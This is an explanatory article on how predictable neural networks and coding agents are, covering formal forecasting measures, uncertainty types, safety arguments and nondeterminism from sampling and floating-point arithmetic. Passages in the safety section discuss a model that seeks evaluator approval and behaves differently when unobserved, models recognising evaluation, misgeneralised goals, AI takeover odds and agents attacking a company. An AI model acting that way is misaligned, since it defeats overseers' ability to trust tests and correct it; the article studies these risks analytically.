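# Predictability as a research goal for neural networks

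## What it means for a network's behaviour to be predictable

Research on the predictability of neural networks studies how well people can tell in advance what a trained network will do, especially in situations its developers never tried and in long tasks it carries out alone. Firms are interested because they want to know which tasks an AI system will complete. The research also matters for safety, since some researchers hold that people can trust, restrict or correct a system only if they can anticipate its failures.

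A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. To set them, a training program repeatedly runs examples through the network, computes a number (the loss) that grows as the network's answers get further from the right ones, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) point out in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that training lowers the average loss on the training examples, but this average only estimates the loss that matters in use, which is the expected loss on everything the network will meet.

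A language model is a network trained to predict text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. A sampling program then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the program always picks the most probable token, which should remove all randomness, though in practice a little remains.

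An agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that lets the model act by running commands or editing files. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes the loop that most agents follow. At each step, the model receives the whole record so far and writes a response, which may contain a command. The environment runs the command and returns its result. The response and the result are both added to the record, so anything the model writes early on stays in its input for the rest of the run. A complete run, from the instruction to the end of the task, is called a rollout (Bjarnason and colleagues call it a trajectory).

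### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave the subject its modern framing in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They started from the fact that the loss of large models fell along a very regular curve as developers added computing power, data and weights. The curve is a power law, which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and it held over several orders of magnitude. A developer could therefore forecast a model's loss before paying to train it.

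The same developer could not forecast what the model would be able to do. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of three-digit addition in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Versions with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the 175-billion version got 80%. The loss can fall smoothly despite such a jump because it is an average over a huge and varied body of text, very little of which is addition. They compared this to the weather, where single days are harder to forecast than seasonal averages.

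They also pointed out that a model's inputs and outputs are open-ended. An ability can stay unknown until somebody types the input that draws it out. For example, players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, found ways to make it discuss any topic. The output also varies even when the request stays the same. These observations concern models that are now several generations old, and researchers have since disputed how abrupt the jumps in ability were. But the observations still show that whether a model is predictable depends on what is being predicted, since GPT-3's loss was predictable but its ability to do addition was not.

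### A relation between a system and a forecaster

A complete question names the system, the forecaster, the information that the forecaster has, and the quantity to forecast. Zhou, Casares and colleagues, in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, which appeared in its journal version in January 2026, turned this into a formal definition. They do not require anyone to foresee everything a system does. Nobody can foretell each movement of a self-driving car, and a passenger has no need to; the passenger wants to know whether the car will arrive safely. Zhou and colleagues call an outcome of this sort "validity", and it can stand for correctness, safety or anything else that people can measure. They then define the unpredictability *Q* of a system's validity as

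$$Q = \min_{\hat{p} \in F_b} \mathbb{E}\left[ S\big(\hat{p}(V \mid i, s, u),\, v\big) \right]$$

Here *i* is the task, *s* the system and *u* the user. Given these, the forecaster p̂ assigns a probability to each possible value of the validity *V* before the actual outcome *v* is known. *S* is a penalty for the mismatch between forecast and outcome, and 𝔼 averages it over all cases. *F_b* is a family of forecasters that share a limit *b* on their resources, such as data, computing power or the number of facts they may use. *Q* is the average penalty of the best forecaster in this family. *S* must be a penalty that a forecaster minimises by stating honest probabilities. A common choice is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability of success and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting the errors of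 language models, uses the same definition.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the idea with six imaginary self-driving cars. Each completes 62.5% of its journeys, so their average performance is the same. Car A's failures depend on how winding the road is and car B's on how foggy it is. Cars C and D depend on both, and the failures of E and F follow no simple rule in either feature. *Q* is low for A and B even if the forecaster may use only one feature, but C and D require two. Although none of the cars is good, an owner who keeps car A off winding roads avoids most of its failures, while the owner of car E has no such rule. The same reasoning applies to a delivery robot that often loses parcels, provided that its operator knows beforehand which ones it will lose. Zhou and colleagues argue from such cases that predictability should come before performance, which is a much more contestable claim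 than the definition.

How predictable a real system is also depends on what the forecaster knows. Zhou and colleagues cite forecasts of whether agents would succeed or fail in the Animal AI Olympics, a competition built on simulated navigation tasks. A forecaster who knew only the overall success rate got a Brier score of 0.248 (lower is better). For the same agents, knowing each one's own success rate lowered the score to 0.176, and also knowing three facts about the task, such as the size of the reward and its distance, lowered it to 0.154.

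The forecaster can be a person, a separate predictive model or the system itself. Zhou and colleagues describe experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux in which ordinary people forecast an AI's successes. The participants' average Brier score was about 0.25, the score for answering "50%" every time, while a calibrated predictor reached 0.15. They tended to judge the AI as they would a human, and lost trust in it after it got one question wrong that they found easy. Some authors use "predictability" only for the system's forecasts about itself. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), it means that an agent's stated confidence reliably indicates its performance, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) adopts this narrower sense.

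Under this definition, nobody can observe *Q* directly for a rich family of forecasters. Testing any particular forecaster gives only an upper limit on *Q*, because a better one may exist. The preprint of the same paper, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), notes that some phenomena look unpredictable until someone finds the pattern. "Unpredictable" in an experimental result usually means that the forecasters tried so far did badly.

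### The text, the task and the average

How much a forecaster can predict about an agent depends heavily on the level of detail. For example, Bjarnason and colleagues ran Devstral-2, a coding model from the French company Mistral, ten times through SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark is a set of 500 software problems taken from real projects, with automated tests that check whether a repair works.

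Devstral-2's overall score is easy to predict. Across ten runs, it solved 63.5% of the tasks on average, with scores from 61.8% to 65.0% and a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Anyone who had seen a few runs could have predicted the next score to within two or three points.

Whether the agent will solve a particular task is easier to predict for some tasks than for others. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that, in five attempts at each task, the agent solves 49.1% of tasks every time and 76.2% at least once. It therefore fails about 24% of tasks on every attempt and has mixed results on the remaining 27%. A forecaster with a record of earlier attempts can predict the outcome of most tasks with some confidence, but has less confidence about the tasks with mixed results.

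The exact text an agent will produce is almost impossible to predict. Two runs of the same agent on the same task typically diverge within the first 1% of their tokens. Sometimes the divergence affects whether the task gets solved. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, produced 93 identical tokens about a task in the web framework Django. Then one run continued with a plan to search for a piece of code and the other with a plan to check the source. In the first, the model looked in a single file and inserted its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task. But differences in wording don't always change the outcome. Devstral-2 solves about half of its tasks in every run, even though the texts differ from the start.

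*SWE-agent* (2024), which describes an early coding agent built on GPT-4, shows the same pattern. Its six runs on a related benchmark scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, while nearly a third of the tasks were solved in at least one run. Averages are steadier than individual results because chance differences across hundreds of tasks largely cancel out. This holds only while the mix of tasks stays the same. If the mix changes, the average can be harder to predict than individual results. For example, someone who knows the road can predict fairly well whether each trip by Zhou and colleagues' car A will succeed, but can't predict its success rate next month without knowing how many trips will go through the mountains.

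### Uncertainty that knowledge removes, and uncertainty that it does not

Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish two reasons a forecast can fall short. One is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, as when nobody can say how a fair coin will land and studying the coin further won't help. The other is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. A person who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but can find out from a dictionary. Aleatoric uncertainty limits even a perfect forecaster's score. In the preprint of their paper, Zhou and colleagues give the example of a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A forecaster who knows this and says "70%" at every toss gets an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and no other forecast has a lower expected score.

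The Devstral-2 figures allow a rough version of the same calculation. A forecaster who knows only that the agent solves 63.5% of tasks would score about 0.23. One who knew the agent's true success rate on each task would do far better, scoring about 0.06. That estimate is 500 × 0.011², based on a scatter of 1.1 points over 500 tasks, and it assumes that the outcomes of different tasks are independent. Ten runs measure the scatter only loosely, so the 0.06 could easily be off by half. Even so, most of the uncertainty about whether this agent will solve a given task seems to come from ignorance about the task and the agent rather than from chance within the run.

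Whether uncertainty counts as reducible or irreducible depends on what information the forecaster has. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two groups of data points that overlap when the forecaster has one measurement of each point but separate cleanly when a second is added, so the uncertainty that looked irreducible came from a missing measurement. Similarly, a forecaster who could read the random numbers in an agent's sampling program could predict some of the behaviour that otherwise seems due to chance.

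*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues against the common reading of "reducible" uncertainty as uncertainty that more data of the usual kind will remove. It describes uncertainty that no amount of data from the setting of use can remove, although a single example from somewhere else would. This seems right, and it matters in practice because a developer may collect records of ordinary use for years and learn nothing about the case that counts.

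### Determinism, accuracy, interpretability and alignment

A network without any randomness can still be hard to predict. Chaotic systems are the standard example of how this can happen. They follow fixed laws, but tiny differences at the start grow until, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, forecasting even a limited part of the world for a limited time may be beyond any finite observer. Under the formal definition, a deterministic system has zero unpredictability if the family of forecasters contains every computable one, but in practice someone still has to find the right forecaster and run it in time. Conversely, a random process can be predictable in some respects. For example, the average of a long series of coin tosses is easy to forecast.

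A network can be predictable without being accurate. Zhou and colleagues imagine a language model that sorts consumer complaints into five departments and always picks a wrong one. The model is useless, but a forecaster can correctly predict that every answer will be wrong.

They use the same setting to separate predictability from interpretability, the attempt to understand how a system turns inputs into outputs. Suppose the model sends every complaint to the fourth department, which is the right one for 15% of them. This mechanism is easy to understand, and its output is easy to predict. A forecaster who always predicts failure will also be right for 85% of the complaints. But to predict which complaints the model will route correctly, the forecaster has to work out where each complaint belongs, which is the job the model was meant to do.

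Predictability is also different from alignment, in the broad sense of a system acting as people intend or would want. A self-driving car might always take the shortest road home, even if that road is winding and has made its passenger sick before. The passenger can predict the bad ride exactly and may decide to walk instead, but that doesn't make the car any better aligned.

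## Why predictability might make AI safer, and the objections

People argue that predictability makes AI safer because a forecast gives somebody the chance to act before harm happens. Their arguments differ in what is being forecast and in what people can do with the forecast.

### Keeping a system to the conditions where it works

Zhou and colleagues argue from operating conditions. Put as premises and a conclusion, their case is:

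1. For some systems, people can tell in advance in which conditions the system will work safely.
2. People can keep such a system to those conditions and turn down every other request.
3. Therefore they can use the system safely, even if it fails badly elsewhere.

They call the set of safe conditions the "validity envelope" and define it as the largest set of cases over which the system's average validity reaches a chosen minimum and the forecaster's average penalty stays below a chosen maximum. Without the limit on the penalty, the envelope could include cases where the system does well on average but fails unpredictably.

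Zhou and colleagues report, for example, an older experiment in which GPT-3 reformatted messy data. The experimenters trained a small separate model to predict, before GPT-3 ran, whether it would get each item right, and they rejected every item with a predicted chance of success below 1%. This avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. It raised the share of correct answers from 55.2% to 69.2%. Nearly a third were still wrong, which is far too many for any use in which errors hurt people. A stricter threshold would avoid more failures but also lose more correct answers.

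A more predictable system can perform worse. In the Animal AI Olympics, an agent called Sparklemotion was more accurate than one called Juohmaru, but its successes were much harder to forecast. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an operator might prefer Juohmaru. Whether that is sensible depends on how much harm a failure does and whether anyone can catch it afterwards. A programmer with good automated tests can let the stronger agent try and discard whatever fails, but nobody can discard a self-driving car's mistake on a mountain road. Putting predictability before performance seems right for actions people can't undo, but doubtful as a general rule.

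A system that always does harm is also perfectly predictable. Zhou and colleagues accept this, which is why they want high validity and predictability together. On their account, the operator of such a system would find its validity envelope empty and would not use it. But this assumes that whoever has the forecast wants to avoid the harm. A company might foresee that its product will hurt other people and sell it anyway. In that case, the forecast is mainly useful to a court, because liability can depend on whether a risk was foreseeable. Zhou and colleagues would ask whether any diligent method could have predicted the harm, even if the designers did not.

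### Knowing why a network works

An operator has to learn the validity envelope from past cases, which may be a poor guide to new ones. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, gives the extreme example of a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up each answer in an enormous table of unknown origin. If the program passes 120 tests, the tester has learned that 120 entries are correct and nothing about the rest. People trust an ordinary calculator because they have a theory of how it multiplies, and the tests support that theory. Similarly, the designers of a steam locomotive could ignore fields and beaches in their safety case because they knew that it would almost never leave the rails. Worden thinks nobody will ever have such a theory of a large neural network, so testing one can never justify confidence in its use.

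Paul Christiano, who returned in 2026 to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, agrees that nobody has such a theory now but is trying to find one. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody knows why a large network does well on its training examples, so nobody can say which changes to its inputs would make it stop doing well.
2. A good enough explanation of the network's computation would allow people to predict this.
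3. Developers could then train a network against these predictions, penalising it for what it would do in other situations as well as for what it does in training.
4. Therefore such explanations would greatly reduce the risk of losing control of powerful systems.

For instance, Christiano can give simple mathematics problems to GPT-5.6, a recent OpenAI model, and count how many it solves, but he can't work out the success rate from the model's weights. He contrasts this with physics and mathematics. If simulated billiard balls keep gathering on one side of the table, someone can usually find out why and use the explanation to predict roughly how strong the effect will be.

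This argument also addresses a weakness in forecasts that rely on tests. Suppose a model has learned to do whatever its evaluators will approve of. It will behave well in every test, and a forecaster who has only the test record will expect it to behave well everywhere. Its behaviour may change once nobody can check or penalise it. Christiano believes that current models can already tell when someone is evaluating them. Ordinary training helps little, because the loss depends only on behaviour during training, where this model and an honest one look the same. A forecaster might be able to tell them apart with an explanation of the computation. One who knew the approval-seeking model's goal could predict both the good behaviour and the change.

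Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing safety methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and ARC's work is meant for that case. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. The plan assumes that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he considers very likely, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour through training, which he thinks is less likely than not. He expects the next few years of ARC's work to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%. These are one person's guesses about his own project.

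Worden would presumably put the odds near zero. He argues that a theory of a network would have to be an unstructured list of billions of weights, usable only by running the network. That conclusion seems hasty, because a gas has far more parts than any network, and physicists predict its pressure without following each molecule. People also know more about a network than about the mysterious table, since they know that training selected it for doing well on related examples. In the Animal AI experiments, a few facts about each task improved the forecasts considerably, so some regularities carry over between cases. But Worden is right that nobody yet has a theory for predicting how far they carry over.

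Worden proposes enclosing the network in a guardrail, an outer system that people understand and that can veto anything the network suggests. People would then predict the behavior of the whole system instead of the network's. This is attractive, but Worden adds that the guardrail would need a model of human society as well as of physics, because much of the harm that AI can do is social. Building such a model may be no easier than explaining the network.

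### From the next action to its consequences

Someone could predict a network's next action perfectly and still not know its consequences. Readers of Christiano's plan raised this problem. One asked how ARC would know whether a predicted action leads to catastrophe much later, and whether the method would work for models that keep learning while in use. Another asked about groups of agents that interact for a long time, such as the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

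In other exchanges about the plan, Christiano gave a partial answer. An operator could estimate the probability that a later investigation of an incident would find something horribly wrong. If the estimate reflects how the model works, it should jump when the model starts trying to take over, even though nobody has defined a takeover for the estimator. Christiano conceded that this would miss a takeover that no investigation could discover. He suggested estimating what a much larger investigation would find with every AI system switched off, but called even that far from bulletproof.

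Part of the difficulty of prediction lies outside the network. In chaotic systems, small uncertainties grow exponentially. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* gives the example of weather simulations, which after about ten days are less accurate than a guess based on historical records for the same place. If an agent's action affects the world through a process like this, knowing how the agent works won't be enough to predict the outcome.

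People can still rule out some actions without tracing their distant effects. One of Christiano's readers doubts that a network's weights can reveal whether it serves human purposes, but thought that mechanistic explanations could give strong assurance on narrower questions, such as whether a system read data it wasn't authorized to see or took an irreversible step without confirmation. An operator can forbid such actions regardless of their consequences. Such rules give less protection against a long series of actions that each look harmless.

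### Failures that resemble accidents

Another argument for predictability concerns how capable systems might fail. They might steadily pursue a wrong goal, but they might also fail as a factory does, when one fault spreads and causes harm that nobody intended. The argument assumes that most failures of capable systems will be accidents of this second kind. It also assumes that people prevent accidents by anticipating when they are likely and limiting the damage, because there is no bad intention to find and remove. If both assumptions hold, prediction is central to safety. Zhou and colleagues describe the aim of safety in similar terms, as minimising accidents and other harmful, unexpected results.

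Researchers can test the first premise by checking whether an agent fails differently from run to run or keeps making the same mistake. The premise could be true of some systems and false of others. For example, the failures of a model that had learned to seek approval would follow a pattern, and it would be wrong to treat them as bad luck.

Even if the premise is true, the usual ways of preventing accidents may not work. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argued in 2023 that neural networks are complex adaptive systems, like cities, ecosystems or financial markets. Engineers usually make a machine safe by using reliable parts, separating them into modules and adding backups. Steinhardt thinks these methods don't account for emergence, where the behaviour of the whole is hard to derive from the parts. He thinks they also neglect feedback between the parts, which can cancel an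 intervention or change its effect. For example, when a city builds a highway to relieve congestion, the extra room attracts more drivers and traffic can get worse.

Steinhardt sees some of this in neural networks. They often learn several copies of the same function, which makes it harder to work out what any part does, and users look for prompts that produce new behaviour. But he wrote that the worst features of complex systems, resistance to change and emergent goals, were not yet common in neural networks. The analogy is better as a warning than as evidence. One reader pointed out that Steinhardt treats the US government's separation of powers as a modular design that failed to hold, but doesn't ask how much worse things would have gone without it.

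A system can also be predictable in some respects but hard to control. Steinhardt observes that for parts of the Covid-19 pandemic, people became careful when cases rose and careless when they fell, so each infected person infected about one other. Forecasters could have used this steady number, but many policies changed it surprisingly little. This complicates every argument that people can use forecasts to make AI safer, because they make the forecasts in order to intervene, and a forecast for a system left alone may fail once they intervene.

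Steinhardt's own advice relies little on fine control. He suggests starting training with high-quality oversight, so that a model never trains under overseers it can fool. He would also train models to stop pursuing a goal after a certain point, and he would not build some systems at all.

### Whether people can predict a system smarter than themselves

These arguments all assume that people can make useful forecasts about very capable systems. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) offers a proof that one kind of forecast is impossible. He defines a superintelligence as a system smarter than any person, and argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict its specific actions, even if they know its final goals. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts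 the definition. Yampolskiy repeats the proof in *On Controllability of AI* (2020).

The idea came from science fiction. The writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the forum LessWrong, reproduces Vinge's account. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, makes the general claim that less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. Anyone who always knew where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. The claim doesn't apply to noughts and crosses, because a person can learn the best play and no machine can do better.

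The weak step in the proof is the inference that anyone who can predict an agent's decisions must be as smart as the agent. One of Arbital's readers objected that a person could, in principle, work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper. They would get every move right, but it would take impossibly long, and few people would call them a great chess player. The principle therefore needs a limit on the forecaster's time and tools, and Arbital does specify that the prediction is made without machine aid. A second computer can predict a deterministic program exactly by running a copy of it, but if the program is a dangerous agent, the copy may be just as dangerous.

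Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will always make 100% safe AI impossible. This conclusion goes further than the proof, because a person who can't foresee each action may still know that none will be of a certain kind. Nobody could have listed Deep Blue's moves in advance, but its programmers could be confident that every move would be legal. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can beat chance, and says people can still aim for safer AI.

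Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that no single algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will harm people. A program could, for example, carry out an arbitrary computation and attack people if the computation ever finishes. To judge such programs, the algorithm would have to determine whether any given computation finishes, and computer scientists have long known that no algorithm can do this. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, whose essay calls prediction the most fundamental problem in AI safety, reply that by the same reasoning no algorithm can decide for every program whether it behaves like a calculator. Engineers still build reliable calculators, because they only need to understand the particular machine they are building.

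Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also give their own argument that no simple algorithm can predict whether an intelligent system will act safely. If one could, the system could run it on itself and learn the result of its deliberation before deliberating. They find it plausible that no intelligent system can know this result in advance with certainty. They admit that the argument rests on an intuition, and it applies only to predictions made with certainty. People often predict their own choices with high confidence, for example that they won't have ice cream for dinner. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore accept that probabilistic forecasts remain possible in principle, but they want proven error margins and know of no reliable way to get them.

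### Predicting the result without the steps

The best-known reply to Vinge's principle is that people often predict where a process will end without predicting any of the steps. In Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), a friend drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can't say which way the car will turn at any junction but is confident that it will arrive. A weak chess player can't guess the moves of former world champion Garry Kasparov but can predict that he will beat an ordinary grandmaster. These forecasts are based on what the agent wants and how good it is at getting it.

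*Vingean uncertainty* makes this precise with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. At each turn, a spectator assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. The spectator therefore predicts the same next move for both players, but expects very different results from the game. A strange move by Deep Blue is probably good for a reason the spectator missed, while a strange move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. As a player gets stronger, the spectator becomes less sure of its moves and more sure that it will win.

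One of Yudkowsky's readers compared predicting an outcome without predicting the steps towards it to a thermostat, which keeps a room at 20°C although nobody can say when the heating will switch on. This works because the system keeps correcting towards a target, but the forecaster has to know the target already.

Designers can use a system's goal to predict the outcome only if they know what the goal is. Deep Blue's programmers chose its goal, whereas a modern network acquires whatever goals it has through training. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a maze. Its designers believe that it has learned to solve mazes. When it is released into the world with a supply of red paint, it starts to paint the ground, because it had actually learned to prefer red floors. The designers could not have inferred this from its behaviour in the maze, since both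 goals lead to the same behaviour there.

The forecaster also has to know that the agent is competent, which is reasonable to assume of Kasparov but less reasonable to assume of a coding agent that solves a problem in one run and fails at it in the next. The reply may fit future systems better than present ones, but if those systems have the wrong goals, greater competence makes a bad outcome more certain.

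Finally, someone who can forecast the result still knows little about what will happen on the way. In chess this hardly matters, because the game limits what a player can do. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a novice facing a strong program can't imagine all its moves but knows it won't reach out and upset the board. An agent with access to the internet or a company's files has no fixed set of moves. Yampolskiy points out that any desirable state of the world can be reached in endlessly many ways, and he thinks most of them are unsafe. Yudkowsky's visitor can ignore the route because the driver is a friend who can be trusted not to run anyone over to save time.

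## Randomness in sampling, arithmetic and wording

A coding agent can solve a problem in one run and fail at it in the next, even though its weights are the same and its instructions usually are too. Some of this variation comes from randomness that developers deliberately build into how language models generate text, and some comes from the order in which a processor adds numbers.

### Drawing the next token

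Each token's probability comes from a score that the model computes for it. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, gives the standard rule, under which the probability of token *i* is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here *z_i* is the token's score, *T* is the temperature and the sum runs over all tokens.

Suppose an agent has just written "I will now" and only two tokens are likely to come next, "search" and "edit". If the score for "search" is one point higher, the program picks it 73% of the time at temperature 1 and more than 99% of the time at temperature 0.2. If the score is only a tenth of a point higher, the figures are 52% and 62%. Lowering the temperature removes most of the randomness when one token scores clearly higher, but much less when the scores are nearly tied.

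Two runs that reach this near tie at temperature 1 will get different tokens about half the time. When they do, the model looks through the files in one run and starts changing code it hasn't read in the other. The chosen token stays in the input from then on, so the runs may continue to differ until they end.

Long runs can still diverge even when each token has a clear favourite. If the favourite's logit is one point above the runner-up's, two runs at temperature 0.2 have a 1.3% chance of differing at that token. If every token were like this, about three quarters of pairs would diverge within 100 tokens.

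Developers can try to remove this randomness by fixing the seed, the number from which the program generates its random draws, or by setting the temperature to zero. But a low temperature can make a model worse. Farid found that two older families of models, GPT-2 and Pythia, wrote coherent text only in a narrow band of temperatures and repeated themselves below it. Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, did best on school mathematics at a temperature of 0.6. At lower settings it kept reworking the same step until it ran out of tokens. In the agent experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, a coding model called DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature zero, while Devstral-2 did about equally well at its usual temperature and at zero.

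### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical text

Devstral-2's scores still varied at temperature zero, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, compared with 1.1 at its usual temperature. Ten runs are too few to show that the spread grew.

The cause is rounding, since computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), written by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives the example of a computer that keeps three digits. It would store the sum of 1230 and 23.4 as 1250 instead of 1253.4.

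On such a computer, the order of addition matters. Adding 4 to 1230 gives 1234, which the computer rounds back to 1230, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1230 plus 8 rounds to 1240. A language model's computation contains many long sums, so adding in a different order can slightly change the final scores.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that the highest-scoring token usually stays ahead, so the text doesn't change. The order can flip when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) records a case in which a model had written the same text on two computer set-ups before the next token differed. On one, the next token was "have", with a probability of 46.65% against 46.64% for "know". On the other, "know" led by 49.75% to 43.91%. Rounding had moved each probability by about three percentage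 points, far more than the 0.01-point gap between them on the first set-up.

Yuan and colleagues say the order changes because many parts of a graphics processor work at the same time, and thread scheduling determines the order in which their results are combined. Horace He rejects this explanation. When he repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same processor, the results were identical to the last bit. He also points out that the usual computation in a language model contains no step whose result depends on which part finishes first.

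He explains that a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. With a large batch, each processor core can compute whole sums by itself. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and adds the partial results. This changes the order of addition, so the text one user receives can depend on how many other people are using the server.

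On this account, the server is deterministic. Someone who knew every request and how the server had grouped them could in principle predict each output exactly. The variation looks random to a user who knows only their own request.

### Making the arithmetic repeatable

To see how much this matters, He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts had the same first 102 tokens. They first differed in Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", so most of the 80 versions must have diverged later.

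He then replaced the relevant parts of the software with batch-invariant versions, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, when the model combines information from 1,000 earlier tokens, the new software always splits the sum into pieces of 256, with a shorter piece at the end. The standard software splits it into however many pieces will keep the processor busy. With the new versions, all 1,000 texts were identical.

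The fix makes the model run more slowly. On the smaller Qwen3-8B, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. An improved version took 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the standard software. He had not tried hard to make it fast, so the slowdown may shrink. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, adopted the same approach.

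Batch-invariant software gives repeatable results only while the hardware and the rest of the software stay the same. Yuan and colleagues ran models at temperature zero on twelve set-ups that differed in the type and number of processors and in batch size. Over 90% of one reasoning model's answers to a set of mathematics problems diverged at some point between set-ups when it ran in the common 16-bit format BF16, compared with 2.2% in a 32-bit format, which stores more digits. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) finds that outputs can also diverge when the only difference is the software that runs the model.

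The set-up affected scores less than it affected texts. On the same problems, the reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about one point across the twelve set-ups. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the standard deviation was 9 points, which is fewer than three answers because the test has only 30 problems.

Using 32 bits throughout doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It kept divergence below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than the full 32-bit version.

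### Rewording a request

Rewording a request changes the tokens the model receives, which can change the scores for the next token even if the meaning stays the same. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) measured this with ARC, a collection of multiple-choice science questions. Two models with about 7 billion weights each were 6 to 10 percentage points less accurate on paraphrased questions than on the originals. Mistral-7B-Instruct had the largest drop, on the easier questions, where it had scored 84% with the original wording. Some answers changed from wrong to right, so paraphrasing changed the result on more questions than the drop in accuracy suggests.

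Part of such a drop may come from the test. A clumsy paraphrase can make a question harder for anyone. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried 12 prompt templates on seven models, including members of the GPT and Gemini families. They found that much of the apparent sensitivity to wording came from rigid scoring, such as marking a correct answer wrong because it used a synonym. They conclude that modern models handle different wordings better than people had believed. This is a good reason to doubt older claims that formatting alone changes accuracy by tens of points.

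A more recent paper, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), measures how often models put the living subject first in scenarios such as rain falling on both an unframed watercolour and a dog in a waterproof coat. Across 262 prompts, paraphrasing produced no statistically reliable shift in that rate in four models. But individual choices can change in both directions without changing the average, so this doesn't mean that a user can predict the answer to a particular rewording.

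Models used to grade other models' answers seem less steady. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the grading instructions in four ways and had people check that the task was unchanged. An automatic measure put the similarity in meaning at 0.93 on average, yet the grades agreed poorly. Overly strict marking is a less likely explanation here, since the models gave the marks themselves. A forecaster who relies on such grades may therefore be learning partly about the wording of the instructions.

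### How fast nearly identical runs separate

The simplest way to measure divergence is to count the tokens before two runs first differ. For agents, researchers can count actions instead, which gives rather different results because two runs can differ in wording almost from the start and still take the same steps. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tests four models ten times on each of 100 tasks. By the second step, Llama's actions had diverged on about half of the tasks, compared with only 4–6% for Claude and GPT-5.

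*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that ambiguous instructions affected consistency more than the choice of model did. Sixty percent of the divergences between runs began within the first two steps.

Some researchers have tried to borrow a rate of divergence from physics. In a chaotic system, a small difference *d*₀ between two starting points grows roughly as

$$d(t) \approx d_0 e^{\lambda t}$$

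where *t* is the number of steps and λ is the Lyapunov exponent. If λ is positive, the difference grows exponentially. At 0.1 per step, for example, it doubles about every seven steps. If λ is negative, the difference shrinks.

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, looked for this pattern in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights. They slightly altered the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model and ran the model at temperature zero. In about 90% of pairs of runs, the text was identical at first, and the difference between the internal states sometimes shrank. Then one token differed and the runs diverged abruptly. An exponential curve fitted this badly, so Jaca and colleagues could not give one reliable exponent for the model. They recommend also measuring the time to the first different token.

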